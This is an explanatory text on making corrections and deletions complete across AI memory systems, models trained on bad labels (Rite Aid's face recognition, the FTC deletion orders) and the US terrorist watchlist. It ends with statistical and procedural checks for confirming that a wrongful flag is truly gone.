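Deleting an original note often leaves its summaries in place. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent invented secrets, stored a summary of the conversation and deleted the message that contained the secret. When they asked for the secret, the agent revealed it about two-thirds of the time, while agents that had never received the secrets revealed none. The summary repeated the messages word for word, so this copy was easy to find. Removing or rebuilding every summary made from the deleted message stopped the leaks, but the researchers had a complete record of which summaries those were. A filter that stopped the secret from being stored again, much like a suppression record, left the existing summary in place.

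Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary memory systems in *MEMOREPAIR* and found that 70 to 94 per cent of the affected memories stayed in use after someone deleted, corrected or replaced their source. Their own system first withdraws everything derived from the source, then tries to rebuild it. This brought the figure to zero when the system had a complete record of which memories came from which source. *MemTX* (2026) takes a similar approach, and also reverses the agent's past actions where it can and logs those it can't reverse, such as a refund already paid.

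A correction can also appear to work while the system still stores the error. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 135 requests to forget or replace facts, and no system fully satisfied more than 1.5 per cent of them. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time after a request to replace a fact. But the systems still stored the old value, and none resisted more than 30.5 per cent of the attempts to extract it. If the woman asked the assistant about her fraud status, it might answer correctly and still store the accusation.

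Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that one popular memory program, mem0, writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table. Their alternative, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on all the input the model had when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message makes all the memories derived from that message unreadable, even in old backups, without anyone having to find them.

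The drawback is that this also deletes a lot of other information. If users delete 1 per cent of messages at random, a note written from four messages has a 0.99⁴, or 96 per cent, chance of surviving. A summary of a whole session may draw on more than a hundred messages, so it is much less likely to survive. In the experiments, deleting 1 per cent of messages erased 73 per cent of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8 per cent when it worked from four messages at a time. An assistant that handles files about people should therefore write its notes from small pieces of text.

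Correcting an error, unlike meeting a privacy request, may not require removing everything derived from it. Chae and colleagues had a model record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. At the greatest depth they tested, following those links reached only half of everything derived from a corrected fact, but at least 95 per cent of the conclusions that had become wrong. The same number of random links reached about two-thirds. Many of the conclusions that the model's links missed could stay, like the housing flag that also rested on unpaid rent.

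Lineage records do not cover facts that someone mentioned twice. *MemCut* (2026) found that 85 to 99 per cent of facts were still recoverable from the agent's other memories after researchers deleted the messages that disclosed them.

### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC sometimes makes companies delete models along with the data behind them, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to Mintz (2024), the agency first did so in 2019, when it ordered the deletion of any algorithms Cambridge Analytica had derived from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 it gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy models developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data.

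Those orders concerned data that the companies should not have had, though the data could have been accurate. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants have since extended the remedy to other cases. The case closest to a mistaken judgement about a person is that of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain.

From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Two contractors helped it build a database of "persons of interest" from tens of thousands of images. The images came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, and many were of poor quality. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), when the software matched a customer to an entry, it alerted staff by email or through a phone app. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to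 leave and calling the police if they refused.

The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search and publicly accuse customers. CBS News reported that one employee searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distraught. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. According to the FTC, the software generated more than 900 alerts for one person over five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. A check for impossible journeys would have caught this error.

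Rite Aid later switched to software that let employees report a "bad match." The company required these reports, but the FTC said it did nothing to make sure employees filed them. The reports could have shown which entries kept causing false alerts. A false match that nobody reported looked the same in the records as a correct one, so a model trained on the alerts would have learned the mistakes.

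Rite Aid replied, in remarks quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, that this had been a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier. Under the settlement proposed in December 2023, the company would stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It would also have to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. If it later used such a system, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing. Because the company was bankrupt, the order needed approval from the bankruptcy court as well as the district court.

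Deleting the stored images would do most to stop the false alerts, because the software compares each customer's face with them. Deleting algorithms matters if Rite Aid or a contractor used the images to develop them. Rite Aid must also tell third parties to delete their copies, but the instruction does not prove that they did. None of these deletions would withdraw a report that an employee had already made to the police.

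The FTC may use this remedy less in future. One of its commissioners, Mark Meador, called such deletions "the more extreme measures", although he said all options were still on the table (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The agency has also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, as a burden on innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*.

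### One wrong label or thousands

Meador also said that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Destroying the benefits agency's model because of the woman's label would fail that test, since the next model might give her the same score.

| What went wrong | For the people affected | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong label | An override | Correct the label before the next scheduled training |
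| Many wrong labels with a common cause | Overrides, and a review of past decisions | Stop using it, look for the other bad labels, then retrain |
| Labels from a method that cannot prove fraud | The same | Discard the labels and any model built on them |
| Correct labels from uneven investigations | A check on whom the agency investigates | Adjust for the number of investigations, then retrain |

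The third row would apply to a model trained on Robodebt's averaged debts.

To test whether one label matters more than expected, the agency can train a second copy of the model with the woman's label corrected and compare the two models' scores for all its claimants. If three people drop below 0.90, a caseworker can review those three, and the agency can leave the model in place until its next training. If 400 do, the agency should replace the model. Training can give slightly different results each time, so staff should repeat both runs to see how many people cross the threshold by chance.

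Retraining a model to correct an error about one person can be urgent if an override can't reach every use of the model. The agency may have given copies to other authorities, and each copy would need the override too. An override is even harder to apply to a language model trained on case files, because the model might repeat the accusation in different words whenever somebody asks about the person, and a block on the fraud register would not prevent that.

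## Checking that the correction is complete

The benefits agency now wants to close the woman's case, and a manager asks three staff members whether the fraud flag is gone. All three give correct answers, but to different questions. The first says yes because the agency sent every recipient a correction notice, and the second says yes because the register no longer lists her. The third has phoned the housing authority and learned that she is back in the queue with her original date.

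### Sent, applied and no longer treated wrongly

A log of notices, with dates and addresses, is good evidence that the agency sent the correction. Confirming that a recipient applied it requires checking the recipient's live system. Someone also has to check what happens when the affected person next applies for something, and whether the old refusals and debts still stand, to find out whether people are still treating her wrongly.

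Officials can stop treating someone wrongly while the entry stays in place. Police in Oklahoma City agreed to stop using a watchlist entry as a reason to pull Saadiq Long over. They could not change the entry, and their agreement does not bind police in other cities.

In one case involving the terrorist watchlist, staff sent a correction but one system did not apply it. In 2006 the Terrorist Screening Center ran two linked copies of the list, a newer one that received nominations and an older one that exported names to most screening agencies. *Data Accuracy and Timeliness*, part of a 2007 audit by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, reports that a deletion on 20 December took effect in the newer copy but not the older one, so the center kept exporting the name for nearly two months. Officials thought that the day's file had contained both a change and a deletion for the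 same record, and that the older software could not handle both together.

The deletion stayed in the queue, leaving in place an entry that should have been removed. On 6 February another agency nominated the person again, and on 21 February the old deletion went through and removed the new entry, which should have stayed. This software fault didn't involve AI, but it could happen to any feed that carries an AI system's flags.

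The center's technical staff knew that the two copies sometimes held different numbers of records, but they had not looked into why. When the center investigated in March 2007, it found that the older copy had 33 extra records and was missing five. Comparing totals would have shown a difference of only 28, and no difference at all if the numbers of extra and missing records had been equal. Staff therefore have to compare individual records, which the center began doing every day after the auditors raised the problem.

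### Four checks

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Query each recipient's system after its next scheduled update | The flag is gone and the feed has not brought it back | Reworded notes, saved files, systems nobody thought to query |
| Ask each recipient for the woman's file | What staff wrote about her, including free text | Anything the recipient may withhold or doesn't count as part of her file |
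| Send a test record through the same routes | Whether a withdrawal now reaches each recipient | Old spreadsheets, retyped notes, records that took another route |
| Have an outsider sample corrected cases | How often corrections fail | Copies that nobody listed, and rare failures |

If a clerk deletes the flag by hand at noon and checks at one o'clock, the entry will be gone, but the nightly feed may restore it. The agency's model runs monthly, so somebody should check again after its next run. They should also use the same query as the housing authority's software, since an entry that looks harmless on a clerk's screen may still cause a refusal.

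The woman usually has to request her own file or authorise someone to do it. The copy she receives may be incomplete, as when TransUnion left the terrorist alert out of the one it sent Sandra Cortez. This check is almost useless for the watchlist because, as GAO explains, agencies may answer a freedom-of-information request by refusing to confirm or deny that the records exist.

To create a test record, the agency invents a claimant whose name no real person has, flags her on Monday and withdraws the flag on Wednesday. It warns recipients not to act on the flag, keeps the record out of its training data, and tracks where the flag goes. It may also find the record somewhere unexpected, which is useful to know.

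But a simple test might have missed both of the watchlist's problems. A record that staff added one day and deleted two days later would probably have passed through the older copy without trouble, so the test should include a record that staff change and withdraw on the same day. The FBI was also entering its own international terrorism nominations directly into its file of gangs and terrorist organisations, and the central watchlist's automatic deletions did not reach those entries. A test record sent through the center could have vanished from the FBI's file on schedule while the FBI's own entries stayed until someone at the FBI removed them.

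These checks concern records, so the agency also needs to find out how people now treat her. It can ask her after three months and again after a year, and look into any new refusal. A lack of refusals is weaker evidence than it seems, because she may have stopped applying for flats. For the watchlist, the nearest equivalent is the log of encounters, which records when screeners or police come across someone who seems to match an entry. In 2007 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General suggested using the names that came up most often to start reviews before anyone complained. That works only if officers report encounters properly, and a later GAO report examined ways to improve reporting by state and local police.

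### Three hundred clean copies

Suppose the agency finds that a fault in its model produced thousands of false flags, and recipients have corrected 20,000 copies of them. An outsider checks 300 of those copies, chosen at random, and finds no remaining errors.

If a share *p* of the corrections had failed, the chance of drawing 300 good copies in a row would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. A failure rate of 1 per cent or more would produce a clean sample, meaning one with no failures, less than one time in twenty, so a clean sample of 300 gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the size of a clean sample gives the approximate limit for other sample sizes. A clean sample of 30, for example, only rules out failure rates above about 10 per cent.

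One per cent of 20,000 is still 200 wrong copies. If the outsider finds a single error among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. Correcting that copy doesn't bring the limit back down, because the sample represents the copies nobody checked.

Failures may also be concentrated at one recipient. If a small housing association holds 60 of the copies and has ignored every notice, there is about a 40 per cent chance that none of its copies will be in the sample. The outsider should therefore check a few copies from every recipient as well as the sample of 300.

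The 1 per cent limit applies only to the list from which the outsider drew the sample, because a spreadsheet that nobody listed could not have been sampled.

### How many copies are missing from the list?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works for copies of an error. Suppose one team finds 40 copies, another team searching independently finds 30, and 24 copies are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50 copies. The teams have found 46 different copies between them, so an estimated four are still missing.

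The second team found 24 of the first team's 40 copies, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all copies, its total of 30 means there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 copies overall. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different copies, so about four are still missing. Chance alone could make the estimate wrong by several copies.

The bigger danger is that the searches are not independent. Suppose there are really 80 copies. Fifty contain the woman's name, correctly spelt, and the other 30 are paraphrases, misspellings and files under her brother's name. Both teams search by name, so both miss those 30. One team finds 80 per cent of the 50 and the other finds 60 per cent, which gives 40 and 30 copies, with about 24 in common. The formula still gives a total of 50, which implies that four copies remain to be found, when in fact 34 do. The estimate is too low because both teams are good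 at finding the same copies, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

Searches can also overlap too little. If one team mostly reads databases and the other mostly reads emails, they might share only ten copies, and the estimate would be 120. That estimate would be too high, but people would at least keep looking. Underestimates are more likely in practice, since most searches begin with a name or a reference number, and data-lineage records also miss retyped notes. The agency should make the two methods as different as it can. For instance, one team could follow the transfer logs while the other reads a sample of case files in full. Even then, the agency should treat 50 as a probable minimum.

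### Sixty days, or three years

The Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has checked several times how well the FBI removes people from the terrorist watchlist. Its 2009 report, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices*, covers investigations that field offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis opened or closed between late 2005 and early 2008. The FBI had listed most of the people in these cases because it was investigating them, not because of a mistaken match, and generally had to remove them when it closed the case. Forms and approvals delayed removals, and they could delay the removal of a false AI match just as easily.

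| Outcome of 85 closed cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Removed late, after 60 days on average | 61 |
| Still listed, against FBI policy | 7 |
| Removed properly, or kept on the list for a good reason | 17 |

The FBI had no deadline for removals at the time, so the auditors judged lateness by the deadline for adding people, which was ten working days. Screeners or police encountered nine of these people a total of 13 times after they should have been removed from the list, and at least six of those encounters delayed a journey. At least one other traveller was affected because somebody mistook them for one of the nine.

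In August 2008 the FBI gave field offices ten days to send in the removal form. The deadline was sensible, but headquarters had contributed to 56 of the 61 delays.

The auditors then checked a different list. Nearly 24,000 of the FBI's 68,669 watchlist identities carried a case code that was out of date or unrelated to terrorism. In the same three offices, these identities belonged to 101 people. The FBI could not justify keeping 59 of them on the watchlist and removed them, on average 1,112 days after their cases had closed. Two of them were dead, and screeners had encountered ten of them 49 times in total.

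The watchlist still wrongly included 8 per cent of people in the closed cases and 58 per cent of people with odd codes. Neither figure describes the whole watchlist, but auditors who had sampled only recently closed cases would have missed the people left on it for three years. They also could not have found these people from the FBI's own count of 2,488 removals processed in the 2008 financial year, because it doesn't include people whom nobody had asked to remove.

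A further audit in March 2014 found that the FBI took an average of about 78 days to remove cleared former suspects, according to The Washington Times (2014). Removals had not necessarily slowed down, since the 60-day average covers only late removals and the two audits may have looked at different groups. The Washington Examiner's *FBI needs two weeks to add person to terrorist watch list* reports that the FBI's case system did not record whether agents had submitted somebody to the watchlist. An agent closing a case could not rely on that system to show whether there was a listing to remove.

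The FBI had improved much more at adding people to the list. Courthouse News reports that in 2009 the auditors found the FBI had failed to list the subjects of 15 per cent of the investigations they checked, and that in 2014 they found no such cases. These priorities are easy to understand, because an official who leaves a terrorist off the list may have to answer for an attack, while leaving an innocent person on it mostly harms that person.

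In 2009 the inspector general recommended deadlines for the headquarters units that process removals. In 2025 GAO was still asking the National Counterterrorism Center, which handles most removals before they reach the watchlist, to set time frames for US citizens and residents and to monitor whether it met them. The center had completed neither step by August.

That month, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025). The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to run monthly random audits of its own nominations and report any error to the watchlist's managers within 24 hours. If a correction had not taken effect after 30 days, the department would have to ask why. This follow-up is the best part of the bill because it makes the department check whether the corrections it sent were applied. But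 the department would be auditing itself, and the 2007 audit showed how many errors the screening center's own reviewers had missed.

### An oath or a test

When a court orders officials to swear that they have corrected a record, the organisation that holds the record pays for the search. That is fair, although the person the record is about may first have to pay lawyers to get the order. Independent testing costs more because a second group has to investigate separately. For the 2009 audit, the inspector general's staff did more than 100 interviews and read case files in three cities, at public expense. The benefits agency could use its contracts to make the organisations that receive its records pay for a yearly test, but it should choose the tester itself.

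The threat of prosecution for perjury deters officials from knowingly swearing to something false, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes. At the start of the 2007 audit, the screening center's chief information officer told auditors that the two copies of the watchlist were linked to make sure that names went out properly, and he was surprised to learn that they didn't match. In January, he could have stated under oath and in good faith that a name was gone while the older copy was still exporting it. A tester can also be wrong, and usually faces no criminal penalty for it, but someone else can repeat the test.

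Some people can test a secret system even when the person concerned can't. The inspector general's staff read the FBI's files and published the totals without the names. A company that wants to protect its model can likewise let a tester run records through it without seeing the code.

But the tester must be able to report bad news without losing the job. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) describes how the Trump administration dismissed inspectors general across the government. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members can examine classified data, still had only one member in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). GAO, which works for Congress, is harder for a president to silence, but its public report on the watchlist omitted details that agencies considered sensitive.

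A sworn statement is most useful for claims that no sample can establish, such as "we hold no other copies". It should list every system the official searched, with the query, date and result for each. A tester can then check some of those entries and spend the remaining time looking in places the official left out. The five agencies' declarations in Ibrahim's case could have supplied such a list.

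### Before closing the case

The agency should be able to answer yes to each of these questions, and keep the evidence for each answer:

- Has somebody queried every known recipient's live system since its last scheduled update, and since the model last ran?
- Has the woman, or a reviewer with access to secret material, read what each recipient still holds about her?
- Have two different kinds of search looked for unlisted copies, and has the agency followed up the gap they suggest?
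- Does a test record disappear everywhere after a withdrawal, even if staff change and withdraw it on the same day?
- Has somebody outside the correction team checked a random sample, including a few copies from each recipient?
- Has every decision that used the flag been made again without it?
- Has she applied for something since, and got an answer that didn't depend on the flag?
- Does a named person have a date on which to check again?
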